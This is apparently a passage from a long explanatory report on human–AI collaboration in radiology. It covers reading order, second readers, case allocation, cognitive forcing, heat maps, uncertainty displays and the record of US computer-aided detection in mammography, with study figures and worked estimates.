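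The red flag had a large effect on those who saw it from the start. They reported 20% of findings that the model scored just below the 60% threshold for a flag, and 48% of those it scored just above. In the group that answered before seeing the flag, the figures were 25% and 40%. The model's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the flag probably caused most of the jump.

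Later experiments with prostate scans also found that radiologists were reluctant to revise. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists diagnose 75 MRI scans, first alone and then with a model's prediction. At least 30 days later, each radiologist learned how accurate they and the model had been, then read 100 scans with the prediction visible from the start. Fifty scans appeared in both rounds, and for these the results were:

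| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% |
| Answer first, then see the prediction | 65.7% |
| Prediction from the start, after feedback | 64.7% |
| Model alone | 70.0% |

The radiologists followed the model slightly more often in the second round, but the two ways of using it did not differ significantly in accuracy. In the first round, they changed their diagnosis in only 20.4% of disagreements. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time. Because both they and the model chose between cancer and no cancer, the model was right in the other 56%. They therefore missed some correct answers by not switching, but fewer than they would have missed with a very accurate model.

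The second round changed both the order and what the radiologists knew about their own performance, so its results don't show the effect of either change alone. They do suggest that telling readers the model is more accurate isn't enough to bring them up to its accuracy. Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' aided answers by majority vote. The vote was right on 55 of 75 scans in the first round, compared with 52 for the model, and on 75 of 100 in the second, compared with 76 for the model.

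Readers sometimes change their first answer. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested an agent that works with language rather than a specialised image model. Doctors who gave their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing strongly with the agent. The comparison with doctors who saw the output from the start is difficult, because the first group had five specialists and the second had three specialists and three trainees. Still, supporting evidence may persuade a doctor to reconsider a diagnosis when a flag alone does not.

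Answering before seeing the model's prediction can also take longer. In Chen and colleagues' study, radiologists spent a median of 123 seconds on a scan alone and 145 seconds once they had also reviewed the prediction. When the prediction was visible from the start, they took 116 seconds. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies of lung nodules on CT, found a similar pattern. Reading first and then checking the AI's marks added an average of 78 seconds per case, while showing the marks from the start saved 11 seconds, but neither change was statistically significant.

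Showing the output only on request could save some of that time, but a radiologist asks for help when she is unsure, so she won't ask about a tumour she hasn't noticed. In the earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review, help on request reduced reliance and improved results, but made decisions take longer. Most of this research used lay people, who may ask for help at different times than radiologists would.

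### A second reader who checks the model

If the model reads first, a radiologist has to review its opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared this with reviewing a colleague's opinion. They used mammograms of 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw boxes drawn by either a commercial model or one of five other radiologists. The boxes looked the same either way. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader whether a person or the model had drawn the boxes.

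The odds that a second reader overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the model. Yet the final decisions were less accurate:

| | Model read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers had more false positives to correct when the model read first than when a radiologist did. The researchers had set the model's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, and at that setting the model alone had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The second readers removed many of the model's false positives, but specificity was still lower than when a radiologist read first.

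Sossavi and colleagues attribute the lower final accuracy to the model's lower specificity, but the second readers' scepticism also did harm. The second readers dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the model. If they had kept those marks, sensitivity with the model reading first would have been about 92%, slightly higher than with a radiologist reading first.

The doubled odds may also overstate how much more critically people treat a model. The comparison accounts for whether the first opinion was wrong, but not for how obviously wrong it was. Second readers corrected 63% of the model's false marks on large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist reading first would probably not have marked many of those deposits, so some of the model's errors may have been easier to spot than a radiologist's.

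The researchers randomised disclosure, so its effect is easier to interpret. Second readers corrected an error by the model in 19.1% of readings when they knew that it had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. They dismissed seven correct marks with disclosure and six without. The higher correction rate is a good reason to tell readers whether the model made a mark, although 13 dismissals are too few to rule out that disclosure leads readers to dismiss more correct marks. The readers had seen a summary of the model's performance and typical mistakes, and readers without one might react differently.

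Second readers were better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed cancers, whether the model or a radiologist read first. They corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). In a clinic, the same readers might have done better because they could compare the images with earlier mammograms, or worse because cancer would be much rarer. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, the researchers estimate 208 recalls per 1,000 women with the model first and 168 with a radiologist first. Both rates are at least twice the American rate of 83 per 1,000.

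Readers may not stay so sceptical. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers the routine use of a model that detects clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the model's positive findings in the first year, and disagreement fell sharply afterwards. The agreement rate alone can't show whether they learned when to trust the model or stopped checking it as carefully.

Arbitrators can also reject correct model output. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's model as a replacement for the second radiologist, using the past mammograms of 45,602 British women. Twenty-two readers arbitrated the cases in pairs. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the model and 48.0% with two radiologists, and specificity was 96.8% with the model and 96.5% with two radiologists. The sensitivities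 are low because follow-up lasted 39 months.

The first radiologist or the model had flagged 32.4% of the women whose cancer appeared between screenings, but arbitration reduced the share due for recall to 8.8%. The arbitrators overruled the model on 93 women with cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known location, the model had correctly flagged the woman but had not marked the cancer correctly. Better explanations of the correct marks might have saved some detections, though at least some of the cancers may have been too faint for any arbitrator to accept.

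The model halved the number of initial readings but created more work for the arbitrators. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. A clinic with few senior staff to arbitrate may therefore gain less than it would expect from the drop in initial readings.

### Giving the model and the radiologist separate roles

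Some researchers would avoid these problems by no longer asking the model and the radiologist to judge the same image together. Pranav Rajpurkar, a specialist in medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made the case for role separation in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their three models:

- **AI first:** The software does the preparatory work, such as collecting a patient's history from the records, and the radiologist interprets the images.
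- **Doctor first:** The radiologist interprets the images, and the software then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** The software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

The argument for dividing the work is that radiologists don't know when to trust the model, so merging the two opinions leads to both automation bias and automation neglect. If each has a separate task, the radiologist no longer has to decide how much weight to give the output. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation supports this view, since it assigned few chest X-rays to a radiologist working with the model's help. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar calls case allocation the most promising of the three. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, he also co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has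 a commercial interest in the field.

The first two models leave the diagnosis to the radiologist, though a summary that omits an earlier cancer can still mislead her. Only case allocation lets the software make a diagnosis that no person checks. A breast screening trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested this approach. Mammograms that the software classed as low risk were treated as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. According to the summary on cancer.fr, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers detected from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations.

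One objection to letting the model read some cases alone is that someone must still answer for the cancers it misses. A radiologist can hardly defend a reading she never made, so responsibility has to lie with whoever approved the model, its threshold and the checks on it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* requires final supervision by a radiologist and would send every borderline case to an expert, but this doesn't settle who is responsible for a case that the model wrongly classifies as clear. Rajpurkar and Topol propose pilot programmes and a clinical certification scheme, which could establish that a model is fit for the job but would not decide who is liable when it fails.

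Allocation also depends on reliable confidence scores, which a change of scanner or software can shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that scores shifted enough to require recalibrating the threshold when the model moved from stored images to live use at 12 British sites. If a model only marks images, such a shift adds or removes marks on images that people still read, but if the model allocates cases, the shift can move cancers into the group that nobody reads.

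Checking a sample of the cleared images is a weak safeguard. Suppose a model clears 6,400 of 10,000 women, including two of the 70 who have cancer. If a radiologist reads a random 5% of the cleared images, she has about a one in ten chance of seeing either cancer. If a software update triples the number of cleared cancers to six, her chance of seeing at least one is only about one in four. A clinic would notice such a change sooner by tracking the share of women the model clears, though a stable share doesn't prove that the model is clearing the right ones.

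Allocation also has an advantage in this example. The remaining 3,600 images contain 68 cancers, or one in 53, compared with one in 143 before. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, the radiologists might search these images more carefully.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, supports using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, if each programme tests it locally. It finds no adequate evidence for replacing radiologists with autonomous AI. The 2026 trial strengthens the case for partial automation, but recalls rose, which shows that giving radiologists fewer images to read doesn't by itself reduce the burden on healthy women.

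### No arrangement won every comparison

In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues compared several arrangements in four medical tasks. In one, which they call displacement, a person decides without seeing the model's output. The decision stands if the model agrees with it; otherwise, a second person, who also doesn't see the output, decides.

| | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
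|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Model alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Output shown with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Answer first, then see the output | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement came first in three tasks, though its lead over answering first on the spine X-rays was within the margin of error. If p is a person's accuracy, m is the model's and their errors are unrelated, its expected accuracy is:

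p·m + (1 − p)·m·p + p·(1 − m)·p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The second covers cases where only the model is right and the second person sides with it, and the third covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. For the knee scans, the formula gives 87%, which matches the result. For endoscopy, the researchers predicted 89%, which was four points too high, probably because some videos were hard for everyone. With the heart tracings, people were right only 54% of the time, so asking another person to settle disagreements discarded many of the model's correct answers.

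The arrangements in the table are not fully comparable. Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement by combining answers that people had already given, rather than having people work under it. People and the model disagreed on 32% of the knee scans, so displacement would also need more labour, at 132 human readings per 100 scans. Some of the gain may come from the second person rather than the arrangement. For the heart tracings, different people worked under the two direct arrangements, and those who saw the output from the start may have been better readers.

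People who answered before seeing the model's advice still did worse than the model alone in three of the four tasks. Like the veterinary experiment, this result suggests that the order many clinicians consider safest can waste a good model's advice.

### Choosing an arrangement

Before choosing, a clinic should have its readers and the model interpret the same local cases separately. If the readers are right on many of the cases that the model gets wrong, it is worth keeping their readings independent of the model's output. If they are much less accurate than the model and fail on the same cases, an independent reading adds little, and showing the output from the start or letting the model decide some cases may work better. The formula for displacement can give a first estimate, but it will be too optimistic if the same cases are hard for both the readers and the model.

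If readers change their answers in only 5% or 20% of disagreements with the model, the clinic could send disagreements to a colleague instead of back to the same reader. It would then have to count the colleague's time and check how many correct marks the colleague rejects.

The best arrangement also depends on what the clinic most needs to improve. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, estimated the effects of 17 arrangements of one model on the same 10,889 Scottish women. Double reading by radiologists had found 106 cancers. Four of the arrangements show how the priorities conflict:

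| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks the images after two radiologists, and a person reviews any it flags | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Model replaces the second radiologist if it agrees with the first not to recall | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both of the above | +11 | −0.8% | up to −31% |
| Model replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |

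A service short of radiologists might prefer the arrangement in the last row, and one that misses too many cancers might prefer the first or third. Only the first row comes from live use. De Vries and colleagues simulated the others, assuming that radiologists would read in the same way if the arrangement changed, so a clinic should test its choice with its own readers. The model also could not read about one in ten examinations, so any arrangement needs enough staff to read those in the usual way.

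Finally, a clinic that lets the model decide cases alone should name a person who is responsible for those cases and can stop the model from deciding them. That person needs to check the threshold before the first case and again after any change to the scanner or software. In the Scottish study, the vendor recommended recalibration before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented it, and the model flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in earlier data. Radiologists still read every image in that study, but if the model had been clearing images alone, the clinic should have postponed the start until it had recalibrated the threshold.

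## Designing screens that keep users questioning the output

After a clinic decides who reads first, it must decide what the reader sees on the screen and what she must do before accepting the model's output. The screen can make her pause, show which part of the image influenced the model, indicate when the model's output is uncertain, or show fewer marks. Each option has a drawback, usually longer reading times, more recalls, or readers rejecting good advice.

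### Making readers think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes users think before they can accept an output. Medicine used the idea long before AI, in checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. Cognitive forcing rests on the theory that people mostly decide by quick rules of thumb and reason carefully only when something prompts them to. If so, users form a general opinion of the software and then follow or ignore its suggestions out of habit, without weighing each one.

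*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it by giving the estimated reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient instead.

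In one forcing design, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise. The last made them wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, other conditions showed the suggestion and its explanation at once, or offered no AI at all. These are the results for picking the right ingredient to remove:

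| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered only 19 of those points.

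Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing helped participants when the AI was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Without forcing, they were right on 8% of the meals the AI got wrong and 56% of all meals, which implies about 72% of the meals it got right. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by five points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when it was wrong, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about a fifth of cases. The five-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but Fogliato and colleagues found a similar tradeoff among veterinary radiologists who answered first. A mammography model at a sensible threshold is also wrong less often than the meal AI, so forcing may help less there.

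Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptance, because people avoid mental effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites an analysis of more than 100 studies that found a dislike of mental effort across many tasks and kinds of people. But people could also trust the AI less because they notice its mistakes, which would help them avoid those mistakes too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or ratings,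 so the experiment gives designers no basis for choosing among them.

The benefit also varied with need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. On the simpler task of spotting the right ingredient, both groups gained about the same, 21 and 17 points. People high in the trait also liked forcing less than the others did.

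### Later tests of forcing

Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies using biased AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

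The results may differ because the tasks do. Anyone who looks again at a plate can see the rice that the AI overlooked. Nothing in a psychiatric case contradicts a wrong estimate of risk as plainly, so more thought may just produce better reasons for accepting it. Mammograms fall somewhere in between, because a second look will reveal some of the tumours that a model leaves unmarked, but others are too faint for any amount of thinking to help.

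Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 people who used a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without protection, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. The experiment provided no evidence that requiring a reply helped, and it may have weakened the warning.

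Research on computer security warnings suggests that people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, although varying its appearance slows this down. A radiologist who has to tick "I have checked the whole image" 100 times a day will soon tick it without checking. People also tend to disregard messages that interrupt a task, so a prompt to reconsider may work better after the radiologist has finished searching an image than during the search. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

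The question a prompt asks also affects how much users rely on the output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they judged the draft. A question about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the task feel harder. A question about what would happen if one step changed worked less well, and asking both questions did not help further. Yet users considered the less effective question more helpful. A clinic that chooses a screen based on its radiologists' preferences could likewise end up with the less effective one.

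All of these experiments used tasks other than reading images, and most participants were not specialists. The closest test with radiologists varied only whether they answered before seeing the output. Pesapane and colleagues showed six breast radiologists BI-RADS recommendations, some deliberately altered to be wrong. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the wrong recommendations biased the decision in 36.1% of cases when radiologists saw them before giving their own answer, and in 33.9% when they had already answered.

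The Swedish MASAI trial used a forcing step in real screening. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trial's radiologists read each mammogram without the model's marks before looking at any. The trial found more cancers without raising recalls. But unlike ordinary double reading, it also showed radiologists the model's marks and used the model to sort cases, so we can't tell from the result whether hiding the marks at first made any difference.

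Training is the usual alternative to cognitive forcing. In an editorial on the Nottingham eye-tracking study, quoted by AuntMinnie, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser calls for more awareness of automation bias and special care in training residents. But Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

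### Explanations and heat maps

Explanations are supposed to let users catch errors by checking the model's reasoning. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, a common method, colours each part of the image by its estimate of how strongly the features there raised the model's score. The software computes the map after the model has made its prediction, and the network's workings remain too complicated to follow.

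As Pesapane warns his trainees, such a map shows where the model responded but not why. If the colour covers a lump in the breast, the model may have responded to the lump's irregular edge, which is a sign of cancer, or to a surgical clip beside it, which is not. The map would look much the same in either case. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe such methods as approximations and warn of models that are "right for the wrong reason". A model that relies on the clip may fail at a hospital where clips are not associated with cancer.

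Even the location a heat map highlights is often unreliable. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports a comparison of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays. Two experienced radiologists outlined each abnormality, and the researchers measured how well the heat maps and three other radiologists matched those outlines. Grad-CAM performed best of the seven methods, but all seven located the abnormalities significantly less accurately than the three radiologists.

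Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) had clinicians diagnose patients with the help of a deliberately biased chest X-ray model. Explanations of the model's output did not keep the clinicians from being misled by its errors. Prinster and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2024) compared explanations that marked a region of the chest X-ray with explanations that showed a similar earlier case. Marked regions helped physicians more when the model's advice was right, but physicians also accepted the advice more quickly with them, whether it was right or wrong.

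The study by Pesapane and colleagues (2026) points the other way. Their six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with the model's recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heat maps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one BI-RADS category. Heat maps roughly halved the share of these wrong recommendations that led to a biased decision:

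| | Recommendation only | With a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Recommendation shown after the radiologist's answer | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Less experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the recommendation came first.

The session with heat maps always came last, which probably made them look more effective than they are. By then the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already worked with the model once, so they may have remembered cases or learned to distrust the recommendations. The reduction in the odds of following a wrong recommendation shown first was 44% after statistical adjustment, compared with about 62% in the raw counts.

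The planted errors were also unusually easy to spot with a heat map. The researchers changed the category that the radiologists saw, but the model's own analysis of the image may well have been sound. If the heat map still came from that analysis, it could conflict with the false category, for instance by highlighting nothing in a breast labeled suspicious. When a real model makes a mistake, the map comes from the same faulty analysis as the output, so the two are more likely to match. This may be why heat maps helped here while explanations did not help when the model itself was biased.

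In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023, as summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues) found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. For example, a person solving a maze can quickly check a route drawn on it, but following a written description of the route may take as long as solving the maze.

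By this rule, a heat map should help radiologists catch false marks but do little to help them catch missed cancers. When the model marks something, the radiologist can judge the coloured area in a second or two. When the model marks nothing, she can check its answer only by searching the whole image, so a blank map saves her no work. It may even look like evidence that someone has already searched. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction directly with radiologists, but a study could easily do so by reporting the effect of heat maps separately for the two kinds of error.

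Explanations can also lead users to trust the AI without checking its output. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without examining what it contained. In their own experiment, the participants who followed 64% of the wrong suggestions saw an explanation every time. Conti and colleagues recommend explainable AI as a key safeguard against bias in breast imaging, but these experiments do not support so strong a claim.

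Some researchers have tried to make explanations harder to accept passively. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged arguments better when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it stated its reasons. In another, showing only part of the AI's solution made people follow fewer wrong answers than showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. A more radical option is to show the explanation without the recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that this too mainly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking.

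### Showing that the model is unsure

An uncertainty display shows users how far they can rely on a particular output. This could be useful because, in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, the model's intermediate probabilities made radiologists less accurate. Withholding those probabilities, or labelling them as unreliable, might prevent this harm while keeping the benefit of confident predictions.

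A label alone may be too weak. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who also saw the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only its suggestion and explanation. Wording may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people in a medical task the same information as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error, and emphasising the risk protected them better from the AI's biases. "Wrong in 10 of 100 cases" may therefore be a better label than "90% accurate". But a general warning applies equally to good and bad outputs, so it could also make readers reject more correct ones.

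At RSNA's meeting in December 2026, researchers presented a mammogram display that gives radiologists guidance as well as a number. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the display's three zones. The model's positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and its negative results are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

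| | Unaided reading | Standard AI | AI with the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The comparison with unaided reading implies that the researchers tested people as well as the model. But Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, and reports the sensitivity as 93% in one place and 95% in another. Manisha Bahl, the Harvard radiologist who described the work, said larger reader studies were needed.

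There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Negative predictive value is the share of women with a normal result who are free of cancer, and it depends heavily on prevalence. In American screening, a reader who recalled nobody would reach 99.3%. An unaided value of only 66.4%, at a sensitivity of 61.7%, means that around half of the cases had cancer. Sensitivity also rose by 33 points without a significant change in the overall area under the curve, which is odd. This could happen if the study was very small or if the calculation left out the cases in the uncertain zone.

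The weakness of any such display is that the model can be confidently wrong. Suppose a model misses 18 cancers, and that readers find 71% of them alone and 39% with standard software, as in the Nottingham study. With standard software, readers would find about seven. Suppose also that eight of the 18 fall in the uncertain zone, where readers search as they would alone, and ten fall in the rule-out zone. If detection in the rule-out zone stays at 39%, readers find between nine and ten cancers in total. But the screen presents negative results in that zone as reliable, which could reduce detection there. If it dropped to about 13%, the gain over standard software would disappear.

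A designer also has to decide where the zones begin and end. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) offers a method for a related problem, in which the software decides the clearest cases. The method uses the accuracy of the radiologists and the model, and the correlation between their scores, to project their combined performance at different boundaries. On mammography data, the projections showed gains even where the model was no better than the radiologists. The correlation matters because if the model's scores are uncertain for the same images that the radiologist finds difficult, she is left with the cases she is least able to judge. No radiologist worked with these boundaries, so the projections leave out any change in behaviour that the zones might cause.

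### Thresholds and the number of marks

Taib and colleagues advised vendors against adding marks because images with four or more marks took longer to read. Part of the extra time may come from the images themselves, since those on which the software finds more suspicious places are likely to be more complicated and might take a radiologist longer even without marks.

A rough calculation suggests that extra reading time is the smaller drawback of lowering the model's threshold. Suppose a program screens 20,000 women a year, 120 of them with cancer, and lowers the threshold so that the model's sensitivity rises from 85% to 90% and its specificity falls from 82% to 72%. The model then marks six more women with cancer and 1,988 more healthy women. If each newly marked healthy case takes five seconds longer to read, the extra reading adds up to less than three hours a year.

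In the earlier specificity example, readers with the model recalled 3% of healthy women without a mark and 25% of those with a false mark. At those rates, the lower threshold would lead to about 437 more unnecessary recalls. If readers find 93% of marked cancers and 39% of unmarked ones, they would also find about three more of the six newly marked cancers than they would have without the marks. Both estimates are probably too high, because marks that appear only at a lower threshold tend to fall on less obvious cancers and less alarming healthy tissue. Even so, a vendor can't simply lower the threshold until the model stops missing cancers, because the added unnecessary recalls would far outnumber the extra cancers found.

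A clinic can also change how it displays the marks without changing the threshold. It could show only the few highest-scoring marks in each image, which would give readers fewer marks to dismiss but might leave out a real tumour if several harmless lumps scored higher. It could also hide the scores, since low ones may have reassured readers in the Nottingham study.

### Keeping a record of the output

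A clinic's policy on saving the model's output can influence how radiologists respond to it. If the model's marks stay in the patient's file, a radiologist who dismisses one leaves evidence that a lawyer could use if the patient is later found to have cancer. Agreeing with the model is then safer for the radiologist, regardless of what she sees in the image.

In a 2023 pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays by Bernstein and colleagues, wrong AI results led radiologists into errors that they did not make without AI. The effect was weaker when they believed that the clinic would delete the result from the patient's file, or when the software drew a box around the suspicious region. The box fits the rule about the effort of checking, because it gave the radiologist one place to examine. The study is too small to settle the policy, but it is a reason to test the effect in larger groups.

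Saved AI output can also affect patients, since many can now open their own records. A woman who finds an AI mark on her mammogram and a report that calls the exam normal may reasonably worry. Diagnostic Imaging's *Saving AI Output from Mammography Exams Without Causing Unnecessary Patient Worry* (2026) presents saving and not saving the output as options that radiologists were still discussing in October 2026.

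Deleting the output has a serious drawback, because the clinic can't work out later how often its readers followed the model's mistakes or rejected its correct marks. As a compromise, the clinic could keep the output in a quality-control log, separate from the patient's file. This would reduce the pressure on radiologists only if they believed the log would not be used against them, which a hospital may be unable to promise.

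### What ten extra seconds could achieve

If a clinic screens 20,000 women a year, a forcing step that takes ten seconds per examination would add about 56 hours of radiologist time a year. Readers in Nottingham typically spent 25 seconds on a case without marks, so the step would lengthen a typical reading there by 40%. A 30-second wait like the one in the meal experiment would add 167 hours a year. Either total would double if two people took the step for each examination.

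Suppose also that 120 of the women have cancer, or six per 1,000, close to the 6.1 per 1,000 that radiologists found with AI in the first results from MASAI. A model with a sensitivity of 85% would leave 18 of these cancers unmarked. If the step raised readers' detection of unmarked cancers from 39% to 71%, they would find about 13 of the 18 instead of seven. Each of these six or so additional cancers a year would take nine or ten hours of reading to find.

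With these figures, six cancers is the most the step could achieve, and only if ten seconds of forced thought completely cancelled the software's influence. In the meal experiment, forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and the same proportion here would mean two or three cancers. The order of the sessions in Nottingham may also have exaggerated the gap between 39% and 71%.

The step could also make readers more sceptical in general, so that they dismiss some of the model's correct marks. Dismissing six more of the 102 cancers that the model marks correctly would cancel the gain. That is a fall of about six percentage points in their detection of marked cancers, close to the estimated five-point loss in the meal experiment when the AI was right. Extra caution might also lead to more recalls. One more recall for every 100 women would affect 200 women a year.

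Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small share of cases in which it is likely to improve the decision. The unmarked images are the obvious place to look for missed cancers, but with a specificity of 82% they make up about 16,300 of the 20,000, and the step would still take 45 hours. The model's scores could narrow the search. If half of the missed cancers were among the tenth of unmarked images that scored just below the threshold, a ten-second step on those images alone would take between four and five hours and find up to three more cancers. A clinic can check that assumption before it involves any readers, by looking up how its model scored cancers missed in the past.

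## Trying the system in working clinics

The estimate for a ten-second pause relies on reader studies. A model that helps readers in a study may not help them at work, partly because disease is far more common in study cases than in everyday practice. In the reader study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the older marking software. Thirty-one of the women had a cancer that was found only after a normal screening result. The software raised the share of these cancers that the radiologists identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they wrongly recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%.

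In the study, that meant two more false recalls for each additional cancer found. If five in 1,000 women had cancer, the same two changes would mean about 140 more false recalls for each additional cancer found. The number would probably be even higher in a clinic, because most cancers are easier to see than the ones in the study, so the software would help find fewer additional cancers.

A wrong answer in a reader study also has no consequences. At work, a radiologist who dismisses the software's mark may later have to defend that decision in court, and one who recalls too many women fills the clinic's appointments. Study participants may be more careful than usual because researchers will score their answers, or less careful because no patient depends on them. And a study lasts only a few sessions, so it can't show what habits form after a year with the software.

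### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

The United States adopted computer-aided detection for mammography before it learned how much this matters. The Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of mammograms. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The annual cost eventually passed $400 million.

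In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published results from everyday use, which AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* covered at the time. The team linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities had installed the software between 1998 and 2002, all of them the same product:

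| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

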